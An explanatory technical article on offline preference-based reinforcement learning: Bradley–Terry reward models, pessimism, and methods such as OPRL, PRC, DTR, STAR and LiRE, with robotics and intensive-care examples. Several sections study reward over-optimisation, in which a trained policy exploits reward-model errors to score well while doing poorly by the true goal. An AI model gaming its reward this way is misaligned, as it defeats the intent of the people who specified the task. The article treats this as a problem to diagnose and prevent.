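# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning: learning a policy from recorded trajectories and pairwise comparisons

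## Learning from recorded behaviour and pairwise comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making policy from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and a set of judgments about which of two pieces of that behaviour is better. The learner receives no numerical reward and cannot interact with the environment. The approach combines two older fields. Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data, usually with a reward for every step. In preference-based reinforcement learning, comparisons replace rewards, but the learner can usually act in the environment, so people can compare what it has just done.

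Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) first posed the joint problem in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. Researchers were already training policies on recorded data, and the three noticed that people could also compare clips from the same data. A person then only has to watch replays. In one demonstration, the recordings showed a simulated robot travelling between random points on a small grid. A person compared snippets of these trips and favoured those that fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. The resulting policy drove the robot in counter-clockwise orbits, although no recorded trip contained one.

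The setting appeals to people who can neither experiment safely nor write down a satisfactory reward. Intensive care is the usual example. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a mistake in the timing, dosage or combination of treatments can kill a patient, which rules out learning by trial and error. It is also hard to put a number on the value of a treatment for a patient in a given state, but a clinician may still be able to tell which of two courses of treatment went better.

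### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a health-care example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where the actions are the tests and treatments available to a physician and the observations are symptoms and test results. They add that a partially observed version of the model may suit medicine better.

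A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, three steps with a reward of 1 each have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return of the trajectories it produces. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest J.

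In the offline preference-based setting, a true reward function still defines success, but the learner has no access to it. Instead, the learner has an offline dataset of trajectories, each a list of states, actions and next states without rewards. Shin and colleagues place few requirements on these trajectories. They may come from one or more programs, a mixture of people, or random movement, and they need not be attempts at the learner's task. Whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions is called the behaviour policy.

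The offline dataset is accompanied by a much smaller set of preference labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the form that is now standard. Each label compares two segments, which are short stretches of equal length cut from the recorded trajectories, and records whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The number of labels available is the preference budget. Each label takes somebody's time, so much of the research is about needing fewer of them.

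### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn anything from a comparison, the learner needs an assumption about how comparisons relate to rewards. Nearly everyone starts from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), a logistic function of the difference in return. If segment A has a return of 3 and segment B a return of 2, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the returns are equal, and rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.993 for a difference of 5. Under this model, people sometimes choose the segment with the lower return, and do so more often when the two returns are close.

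*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the model into deep reinforcement learning. The paper compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. It adds up the rewards in a segment without discounting, which assumes that the person does not care when in the segment something good happens. It also assumes that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the comparison is. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71.

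The true returns are unknown, so the learner works backwards. It takes a reward model, typically a neural network that assigns a number to each state and action, and adjusts it until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ ( μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A) )

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, and μ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. In the example, a label for A adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds −log 0.27 = 1.31, so a surprising label affects the reward model more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues treat a tie as half a vote for each side (μ = ½) and discard pairs that the person could not compare. In the loss Yang and colleagues give, a tie contributes nothing.

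How much better one segment is than another can be estimated from how often people prefer it. If 100 people compared A with B and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest with A's predicted return about 1 higher than B's. But real datasets rarely contain the same pair twice, and the loss on a single label keeps falling however large the predicted gap becomes. Only regularisation, or other labels on similar segments, keeps the gap to a sensible size. With few labels, neither may be enough, and the reward model then fits the labelled pairs well and everything else badly.

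The labels cannot determine some features of the reward, however many labels there are. Returns of 103 and 102 predict the same choices as returns of 3 and 2, so the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction as long as all segments have the same length; otherwise, the longer segment would receive the constant more often. The scale of the reward is also a convention. Many versions divide the returns by a temperature, and returns of 30 and 20 at a temperature of 10 give the same probability, 0.73, as returns of 3 and 2 at a temperature of 1.

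### Offline reinforcement learning when the rewards are known

Training a policy from recorded trajectories is hard even when the recordings include rewards, and the reason also applies to everything that follows.

Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q(s, a) should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes this sum and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards it.

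Taking the highest Q-value causes trouble because, although the next state s′ is in the data, the maximum is over every action in s′, including actions that nobody took there. For example, if physicians gave a certain kind of patient only low or medium doses of a drug, the network still outputs a Q-value for a high dose, but that value is a guess. The algorithm ignores the guess if it is too low, but if it is too high, the algorithm takes it as the maximum and passes it back to the preceding state as if it were accurate, and from there to the state before that. The policy favours actions with high Q-values, so it learns to prescribe the high dose.

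A learner that can act corrects such mistakes by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate. Levine and colleagues stress that offline training has no such step, so the errors accumulate from one round to the next. They reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which the policy's real performance first improved and then fell sharply as training on the fixed data continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so it differs from ordinary overfitting.

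An action can cause this even if it appears in the data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows the effect with a single decision, no later states, and rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The average of N recorded rewards for an action then has a standard error of 1/√N. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the data, while ten others have a true average of 0 and appear once each. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1, but the highest of the other ten estimates will on average be about 1.54. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose the good one only about 3 times in 100, because its estimate for each of the others rests on a single reward.

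The usual remedy is pessimism: the learner values each action by a low estimate, subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. With a penalty of two standard errors, the good action's value drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the lucky one's from 1.54 to −0.46. The learner now chooses correctly about 90 times in 100. For problems with many steps, Jin and colleagues subtract such a penalty from the Q-value at every step. They prove that, if the penalties bound the estimation errors, the shortfall from the best policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Gaps in the data elsewhere then do no harm. Exploration algorithms instead add the same quantity as a bonus, to draw the learner towards what it does not know.

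A related approach constrains the policy itself to stay near the behaviour policy. This also limits a different kind of error, in which small mistakes during use carry the policy into states unlike those in the data, where it makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues cite a result showing that the number of mistakes may grow with the square of the episode's length, even if the learner sees the correct action for every recorded state. If the learner can collect fresh states and have them labelled, the growth stays linear. However, staying close to the recorded behaviour can be a drawback when that behaviour is poor. If it was random, a strict constraint forces the learned policy to stay fairly random too, even though random data cover every action and would support a much better policy.

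Neither remedy helps when the data are misleading. Physicians give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, often for reasons that the record only partly captures, so a helpful drug can look harmful no matter how often it appears in the data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which used a pessimistic method called conservative Q-learning, acknowledges that the method reduces the overvaluing of poorly supported actions but does not correct the bias in who received which treatment.

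### What changes when comparisons replace rewards

With known rewards, a recorded segment of 50 steps has 50 reward values. A preference label gives one three-way answer about 100 steps, 50 each from segments A and B, and doesn't identify the step that made the difference. If the model gave A a 0.73 chance of being preferred and the person chose A, the training update raises the reward of every step in A by the same amount, in proportion to the remaining 0.27, and lowers the reward of every step in B equally. The reward model can learn which steps matter only from many pairs, where some states and actions appear more often in the preferred segments.

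Since labels depend only on differences in return, pessimism also needs some care. A pessimistic learner asks for the lowest value that a policy could have under any reward function consistent with the labels. But subtracting 10 from the reward of every trajectory is consistent with any set of labels, so the answer could be as low as the learner's assumptions permit, for good and bad policies alike. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a reference. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, gathers all reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the best one does. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value of

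J(π; r) − average of r over the reference trajectories

and takes the worst case over the whole collection. A shift in the level of r affects both terms equally and cancels. They recommend drawing the reference from the recorded trajectories that people compared, because that is where the labels pin the differences down.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) starts with a learner that knows the total reward of each trajectory, then replaces those totals with preferences. Only the reward-fitting step changes, from squared-error regression to logistic regression; the pessimistic policy training that follows stays the same. Zhan and colleagues prove that learning from preferences can require more of the data than learning from rewards observed at every step. The two results are compatible because they start from different baselines,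 and an algorithm can keep the same structure while requiring more of the data.

The learner also has two separate shortages to worry about. Pace and colleagues analyse a method that learns the transition rule from the offline dataset and the reward from labels on recorded trajectories. Their bound on the shortfall from the best policy is a sum of two terms:

shortfall ≤ (transition constant) / √(number of recorded steps) + (reward constant) / √(number of labels)

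Ignoring logarithmic factors, each term in the bound shrinks only with its own kind of data. If both terms are 0.2, the bound is 0.4, and four times as many labels would halve the reward term and lower the bound to 0.3. More labels could never lower it below 0.2, because the rest comes from not knowing what the treatments or movements do. For a hospital with a million recorded hours and 50 labels, more recordings would help little, because most of the bound comes from the reward term. The method is therefore pessimistic about both transitions and rewards, subtracting a separate penalty for uncertainty in each.

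The penalty on rewards guards against reward over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors and scores well on the model but badly by the true reward. Offline learning with known rewards does not have this problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that offline methods need so many labels mainly because of over-optimisation and a poor choice of which comparisons to ask for.

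### Comparing fresh behaviour instead

The best-known preference-based method, developed by Christiano and colleagues, is online. It runs three processes at the same time. A policy acts in a simulated environment and trains on the rewards that the current reward model predicts. The system cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then trains on the updated predictions. This report uses "online querying" to mean running new policies in the environment to produce behaviour for people to compare.

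With 700 human comparisons and no access to the reward, the system performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. People answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With about an hour of comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function was available.

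In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues found early evidence that learning from comparisons can fail without fresh behaviour. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, performance was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy then moved into situations those clips did not cover. The researchers conclude that, in general, human feedback has to be collected throughout learning rather than all at once.

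That conclusion does not settle the matter for offline learning. Their variant fixed the labels but let the policy explore freely, with no penalty for reaching situations the labels told the reward model little about. In offline learning, a suitable penalty can keep the policy near the recordings, where the labels are at least somewhat informative. The recordings can also be far more varied than an untrained policy's first attempts. But the same danger remains, and offline learning rules out the most natural remedy, which is to ask a person to judge the endless rally.

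### Why a hospital cannot use the online loop

Online querying starts with an untrained policy. In the experiments just described, the first clips came from a randomly initialised network, which is harmless in Pong, but on a ward this would mean giving patients random treatments and asking a clinician which of them fared better. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with even a partly trained policy. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, consider such exploration unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, says offline methods dominate the field for the same reason.

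The next obstacle is time, because a simulated game produces a new clip in moments, while a trajectory in intensive care lasts as long as the patient's stay. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes the typical medical case, in which staff make a series of decisions over a prolonged period and only later learn outcomes such as death in hospital. If each round of the loop had to wait five days for outcomes, 100 rounds would take well over a year. Shorter clips would avoid the wait, but clinicians would then have to judge a treatment before knowing how it ended. Late outcomes are also hard to trace back to particular decisions, a problem *Smart Imitator* discusses for conditions as different as diabetes and sepsis.

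A sufficiently accurate simulator would remove both obstacles, but none exists for most of medicine. Researchers can train a simulator on patient records, and *Medical world models* (2026) notes that this reduces the need for unsafe exploration. But the records reflect physicians' habits and how patients were selected for treatments, and a simulator that reproduces these biases can amplify them in any policy trained on it.

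Type 1 diabetes is the notable exception. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of systems such as an artificial pancreas. Many retrospective studies sort irregular records into fixed time slots before training. Frost and colleagues used the simulator's virtual patients to test how policies trained this way perform, which cannot be checked with historical data alone. Policies trained on four-hour slots performed worse than the behaviour they had learned from, although the standard retrospective evaluation had predicted large improvements. Of 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested a policy in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied on historical data alone, so they could not have detected such a gap.

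Robotics faces a milder version of these problems. Shin and colleagues argue that showing a person new behaviour means either running it on a physical robot, which can be unsafe, or building a simulator accurate enough for the results to carry over. Yet Levine and colleagues consider trial and error quite feasible for robots that handle objects. They see breadth as the main benefit of offline data there, since one robot could reuse everything it has recorded on earlier tasks. The case for preventing the learner from interacting with its environment is therefore nearly absolute in intensive care, but largely a question of cost in a robotics laboratory.

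### The environment is closed, the annotator may not be

"Offline" means that the learner cannot interact with the environment, but a fully offline method can still ask people for new labels during training. For example, a clinician can compare two recorded segments, which takes the clinician's time but does not put any patient at risk.

Zhan and colleagues assume a fixed set of labels collected beforehand, as do Yang, Hsu and colleagues. Shin and colleagues let the learner choose pairs of recorded segments that are likely to be informative to compare, for instance because several reward models trained on the same labels disagree about them. A hundred labels on well-chosen pairs may be as useful as several hundred on random ones, so comparing two methods with the same preference budget is unfair if only one of them could choose its pairs. In either arrangement, somebody has to decide whose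 judgments count. Zhao points out that in medicine, learning a reward from preferences may make the goal easier to specify but does not remove the value judgment in it.

An annotator in this setting cannot react to the learner's own behaviour, because the dataset records only other people's. Pace and colleagues partly address this by fitting a model of the environment to the offline dataset, letting candidate policies act inside that model, and asking for comparisons of the simulated trajectories. The annotator then sees roughly what the learner would do, provided that the model correctly predicts the results of its actions.

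## Fitting a reward model first, then running offline reinforcement learning

In the original approach, the learner fits a reward model to the preference labels, uses it to assign a reward to every step in the offline dataset, and then runs an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm as if those rewards were true.

One advantage of keeping the two stages separate is that a researcher can swap in a better offline algorithm without changing the reward model. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* that well-developed methods already exist for each stage. The reward model is also a compact definition of the task that other people can apply to new recordings. The separation has some theoretical support, since the algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement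 Learning?* needed no change to its policy training when preferences replaced rewards.

The method can also use trajectories that nobody has compared. Recordings often accumulate as a by-product of other work, while preference labels are scarce. A reward model fitted to a small number of comparisons can assign a reward to every recorded step, so offline reinforcement learning can train on all the recordings.

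The strongest argument for this approach is that the resulting policy can follow routes that appear in no single recording. Suppose one trajectory runs from A through B to C, another runs from D through B to E, and only E is worth reaching. An algorithm that learns Q-values passes the value of E back to B, and from B back to A, because B is the same state in both recordings. The policy then travels from A through B to E. Researchers call this stitching, and a learner that copied whole trajectories could not do it.

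### OPRL step by step

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) developed the approach in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their method, OPRL, works as follows:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and pair them at random.
2. Train seven reward models on a few labelled pairs. The models share an architecture but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the labels leave little room and to differ elsewhere.
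3. Let every model predict the winner of many unlabelled pairs, and show a person the pair on which the models disagree most.
4. Add the answer to the labels, train the models a little further, and return to step 3 until the preference budget runs out.
5. Assign a predicted reward to every step in the offline dataset and run an offline algorithm on it.

The measure of disagreement is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that score the first segment higher. With seven models, a four-to-three split gives 4/7 × 3/7 = 0.24, a six-to-one split gives 0.12, and full agreement gives 0.

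Counting votes ignores how confident each model is. Seven models can split four to three even when they all put the probability that the first segment is preferred very close to 0.5. Shin and colleagues therefore also tested expected information gain, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is large only when the models make confident predictions that contradict each other. Counting votes did better on three of the five main tasks.

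For the last step, they mostly used advantage-weighted regression, a selective form of imitation. The algorithm estimates V(s), the average return that followed state s in the recordings, and trains the policy to copy recorded actions with the weight

exp((R − V(s)) / β)

where R is the return that followed the action and β is a temperature. With β = 1, an action that led to a return 1 above the average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that led to a return 1 below it gets 0.37. The algorithm trains only on recorded actions, so it avoids guessing the value of untried ones. It also weighs actions state by state, which allows the policy to copy one trip along the bottom of a grid and a different trip up its side.

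### What a few comparisons taught

The simulated robot described earlier learned to drive in counter-clockwise orbits this way. Training on the same recordings of point-to-point trips with different preferences produced clockwise orbits, a Z-shaped path and a path shaped like the digit 2. In a different maze, a policy learned from 25 comparisons to reach its goal by a longer route that avoided a forbidden area.

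The CartPole experiment, which simulates a cart with a hinged pole on top, started from even less promising data. The offline dataset held 1,000 trajectories of random control, each 200 steps long. On average, the pole was upright and the cart in view for 23 of the 200 steps. Training on preferences for balancing raised this to 111. Other preferences taught the policy to spin the pole like a windmill. Steps with anticlockwise rotation rose from 72 to 190, and steps with clockwise rotation from 71 to 128. This measure is lenient, since it counts any rotation in the right direction, while the stated preference was for spinning as fast as possible. Still, imitating this dataset would only have reproduced random control.

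To test how many comparisons the method needs, Shin and colleagues used a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons according to the known true reward. In a small U-shaped maze, 15 comparisons (five random and ten chosen by disagreement) were enough to train a policy that performed close to one trained on the true rewards of all one million recorded steps. A larger maze needed more comparisons, and the researchers suspect that comparing segments suits mazes poorly because the destination matters more than the path.

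Choosing pairs by disagreement helped, at least with advantage-weighted regression. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100, disagreement queries reached 93.5 in the small maze and 86.4 in the larger one, against 78.2 and 71.6 for random pairs. They scored higher on four of the five main tasks and lower on a traffic-merging task. But when the researchers replaced advantage-weighted regression with conservative Q-learning, random pairs scored higher in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 in the small one and 41.1 to 33.1 in the larger one. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of these differences may be noise. If they are not, the best way to choose comparisons may depend on the offline algorithm.

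Six people also tried the method on the larger maze. With their labels pooled, OPRL scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward and 44.8 for a random policy. OPRL therefore achieved about 87% of the true reward's improvement over the random policy. All six people also taught the robot to orbit.

The study is weaker evidence for choosing queries by disagreement. The seven networks could not update fast enough between questions, so each person first labelled 100 random pairs, and the algorithm then picked 15 of those labels. Choosing 15 at random did just as well, at 122.5. On individual participants' labels, random selection was slightly better on average, at 119.8 against 117.3. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool, which contained few especially informative pairs.

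### A constant that no comparison reveals

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, so these comparisons cannot determine the constant. However, the constant can change which policy is best if some episodes end earlier than others.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and the episode ends when it arrives or after 100 steps. Each step costs 0.1 on smooth ground and 0.3 on rough ground. A five-step segment on smooth ground then has a return of −0.5, and one on rough ground has a return of −1.5. If the reward model adds 0.2 to every step, the returns become 0.5 and −0.5. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the predicted probability of preferring the smooth segment is 0.73 in both cases. The returns of complete trajectories, without discounting, tell a different story:

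| Behaviour | Steps | True return | Return with 0.2 added to each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross directly over rough ground | 10 | −3 | −1 |
| Take a smooth detour | 20 | −2 | 2 |
| Wander on smooth ground until time runs out | 100 | −10 | 10 |

Under the true reward, the detour is best and wandering is worst, but the added constant makes wandering best by a wide margin. Subtracting a constant is just as harmful when failure ends the episode. If the true reward for a walking robot is 1 for each step it stays upright, but the reward model gives −1 instead, the best policy under the learned reward is to fall over immediately. Patient records also contain episodes of very different lengths, because a stay ends at discharge or death.

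Shin and colleagues analysed the extreme case of a constant reward. Advantage-weighted regression then favours longer trajectories if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. A policy can therefore look skilled without having learned any preference, because good behaviour in that environment happens to last longer or finish sooner.

Many researchers pass the reward model's output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a way to put several reward models on a common scale. But it doesn't determine the constant, because both versions of the rewards in the example lie well within those bounds. A more reliable solution is to give all episodes the same length, as in the CartPole experiment, where the pole could fall without ending the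 episode. Alternatively, people can compare whole trajectories of different lengths, so that the constant affects the predicted choices.

### How the policy exploits the reward model

The learned rewards can be inaccurate even when all episodes have the same length. Policy training favours behaviour with a high predicted return, so it tends to select behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. Stitching together parts of different trajectories is the method's main strength, but it also increases the number of behaviours whose returns could be overestimated.

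Tu, Sun and colleagues, in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), illustrate this with two starting points, S and T, two midpoints, M and N, and two end points, X and Y. The offline dataset holds four trajectories with these true returns:

- S–M–X: 4
- S–N–Y: 2
- T–N–X: 4.5
- T–N–Y: 3.5

The best path from S goes through M to X and has a return of 4. The recorded trajectories don't include S–N–X, which would have a return of 3. Suppose the reward model overrates the step from S to N (1.5 instead of 1) and the step from N to X (3 instead of 2). It then predicts a return of 4.5 for S–N–X, so the learner chooses that path and gets a return of 3 instead of 4.

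The reward model in this example ranks all four labelled pairs correctly, so checking it against the labels would not reveal the problem. Pessimism about untried actions does not help either, because both steps are in the data and only their combination is new.

Xu, Suresh and colleagues observed over-optimisation in simulated robots. They fitted a reward model to a million labelled pairs of 20-step segments, then let the policy act in the simulator with the true reward hidden. This was not strictly offline learning, but because the policy experienced the real consequences of its actions, any gap between predicted and true return had to come from the reward model. In several runs, predicted and true return moved in opposite directions during training. Although the labels were abundant, they covered only behaviour like that in the recordings, and the policy had come to behave differently.

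### Keeping the policy near the recordings

A common precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the behaviour policy. However, a large enough error in the predicted reward can outweigh this penalty. In experiments by Xu, Suresh and colleagues, the penalty raised the average score over nine datasets only from 57.9 to 58.9, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

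PRC replaces the penalty with a hard limit. It first trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each state, then restricts the policy to actions inside a small box around that network's output. If the network outputs a force of 0.4 and the box extends 0.1 in each direction, the policy can choose any force from 0.3 to 0.5, even if the reward model predicts a higher reward for 0.9. The box also makes the search easier, because it contains far fewer actions than the full action space.

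PRC averaged 74.4. Fitting a reward model and then running implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that avoids evaluating untried actions, averaged 65.3, and the same algorithm with true rewards averaged 81.2. These averages are somewhat inflated because they use the best policy found at any point during training, and identifying that policy requires testing policies in the environment. The limit can also be in the wrong place. If half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the imitating network may output something in between, centring the box on the obstacle. On one mixed-quality dataset from a simulated one-legged robot, PRC scored 47.0 and the ordinary penalty scored 53.1.

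Tu, Sun and colleagues restrict the policy to recorded trajectories instead of recorded actions. They use a decision transformer, a sequence model trained to predict the next recorded action from the preceding steps and the return the trajectory went on to achieve. At run time, the user specifies a high return, and the model chooses actions like those in high-return trajectories. In the example above, the trajectories recorded from S have predicted returns of 4 and 3, so the model follows S–M–X. The false prediction of 4.5 has no effect because it doesn't belong to any recorded trajectory.

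A pure decision transformer gives up most stitching, so their method, DTR, adds some back. The policy minimises

imitation loss − λ × (Q-value of its action)

where λ starts at zero and grows steadily during training. At first, the policy mostly imitates the recordings. Later, it increasingly favours actions with high Q-values, starting from behaviour that the data already support.

DTR also changes how it combines the reward models' predictions. Tu and colleagues found that a typical reward model gave nearly the same reward to very different steps, which left the policy little to learn from. Rescaling the average of several models' predictions spreads the rewards out but also magnifies the errors in them. DTR rescales each model's predictions before averaging them, so that errors specific to one model partly cancel.

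On the same nine robot datasets, with labels from crowdworkers, DTR averaged 82.9. Implicit Q-learning with a fitted reward model averaged 73.3, OPRL 71.7 and the best earlier method 77.4. A simpler combination of a decision transformer and Q-values reached 78.3, so about half of the gain over implicit Q-learning came from combining the two. Keeping λ constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6, and removing the rescaling lowered it to 80.3. With true rewards, the rescaling hurt performance, which fits the idea that it compensates for a weakness of fitted rewards.

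The balance between imitation and stitching is still hard to get right. DTR had the highest average score over the six simulated hand datasets, but on one where the hand handles a pen, it scored 86.6, compared with 93.7 for implicit Q-learning and 104.6 for the pure decision transformer.

### Stopping the reward model from becoming overconfident

Other remedies apply to the reward model and counter the usual loss's tendency to keep widening the gap between the predicted returns of two labelled segments. Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers sometimes answer at random, which weakens this tendency when the gap is large but never reverses it.

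Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), reverse it by softening the labels. If a person chose A over B, the loss treats this as a fraction 1 − ε of a vote for A and ε of a vote for B. It is then lowest when the predicted probability of preferring A is exactly 1 − ε, which corresponds to

R(A) − R(B) = log((1 − ε) / ε)

With ε = 0.1, the target gap is 2.2, so a predicted gap of 5 is too confident and training reduces it. With ε = 0.01, the target is 4.6. Bai and colleagues found that larger values of ε worked better with few labels and smaller values with many, as one would expect if the reward model overfits less with more labels.

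STAR also trains a second, conservative set of Q-values. These estimate the value of the next state using only actions that appear in the data, and a temperature sets where the estimate lies between the average value of those actions and the highest. Training penalizes the policy for departing from actions with high conservative values. In tests where the learner could act in the environment, the best-known competing methods overestimated the value of their policies by 25% and 32%, and STAR by 7%. On a simulated running robot, the return fell from 714 to 609 without the softened labels, to 580 without the conservative values, and to 492 without either.

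The evidence for the offline version is weaker. Bai and colleagues report an improvement of 29.7% over the best existing methods, but STAR's lead over DTR is much smaller in their detailed results. With the same human labels, STAR averaged 58.7 to DTR's 55.9 on four maze datasets, and 91.5 to DTR's 88.7 on four locomotion datasets. On the individual mazes, the standard deviations were between 10 and 17 points for STAR and between 4 and 15 for DTR, so a difference of about 3 points could easily be due to chance. On four robot-arm datasets, STAR scored 77.0, below the 79.3 for inverse preference learning, which has no separate reward model.

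Researchers still often complain of instability. Kang and Oh (2026) write in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* that some offline preference-based algorithms are computationally intractable, while others are unstable to train and vary greatly in performance.

### Getting more from each answer

More informative labels would also make the reward model harder to exploit. The usual procedure draws a new pair of segments for each query, so most segments are compared only once. The label shows which segment is better but little about how much better.

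In 2024, Choi and colleagues proposed building a ranked list instead. In their method, LiRE, a person compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list. The search continues in the upper half if the new segment is better and in the lower half if it is worse. If the person judges the two equal, the new segment joins the other's group. Placing a segment among 15 groups takes at most four answers and establishes how it compares with all 15. The researchers started a new list after every 100 answers, and each answer produced about 11 training pairs on average.

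The extra pairs also carry information about how far apart the rewards are. If C beats B and B beats A, the list adds a third pair, in which C beats A. A reward model that fits all three pairs will place C's reward further from A's than from B's.

LiRE makes a second change, which has nothing to do with lists. It replaces the Bradley–Terry model with

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

and keeps all rewards positive. To predict a probability of 0.73, the reward model must now make one return 2.7 times the other, not just 1 higher. Returns of 1, 2 and 3 in the Bradley–Terry model correspond to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 here, so the differences between good segments become much larger. Adding a constant would change the ratio, so the labels now constrain the constant as well. But every extra step adds to the return, which could again favour long episodes where lengths vary.

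Choi and colleagues separated the two changes on simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 answers from a scripted teacher. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Preference model | Training pairs | Press button | Close box | Pull lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Independent | 9.6 | 10.3 | 50.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | From ranked lists | 12.9 | 22.7 | 57.9 |
| Ratio of returns | Independent | 36.9 | 11.3 | 70.2 |
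| Ratio of returns | From ranked lists | 67.2 | 51.5 | 95.7 |

The lists alone helped modestly, and the large gains came from combining them with the new preference model. OPRL, which chooses its queries by disagreement, succeeded 12.1% of the time on the button task and 4.7% on the box task. With 1,000 answers, LiRE reached 83.1% and 89.1%, not far below the 88.3% and 93.4% achieved by training on the true reward. On a sweeping task with 500 answers, however, OPRL succeeded 94.1% of the time and LiRE 77.5%.

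Ranked lists helped more in a small test with human labels. One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a new button-pressing dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ranked lists raised the success rate from 38.0% to 78.3%, and the ratio model raised it to 90.7%. The test covered only one person and one task, but it suggests that the benefit of the lists does not depend on a scripted teacher's consistency.

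Several people cannot easily work on the same ranked list at once, because each question depends on the previous answer. The method also assumes that preferences are transitive, and a wrong answer early in the search can put a segment in the wrong half of the list and corrupt many training pairs. LiRE still performed well when Choi and colleagues reversed answers at random. On the lever task, it did better with 30% of the answers reversed than the ratio model with independent pairs did with none reversed.

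### Assigning rewards without a reward model

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Optimal Reward Labeling* whether the first stage needs a reward model. Offline algorithms already have ways to handle states and actions outside the data, so they need rewards only for the recorded steps.

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and each segment appears in only one comparison, the rewards that best explain the labels are +1 for every step of the preferred segment and −1 for every step of the rejected one. This is because increasing the reward of any step in the preferred segment always reduces the loss, as does decreasing the reward of any step in the rejected one. When the same state and action occur in both kinds of segment, the researchers average these values, so a step that appears in three preferred segments and one rejected segment gets 0.5.

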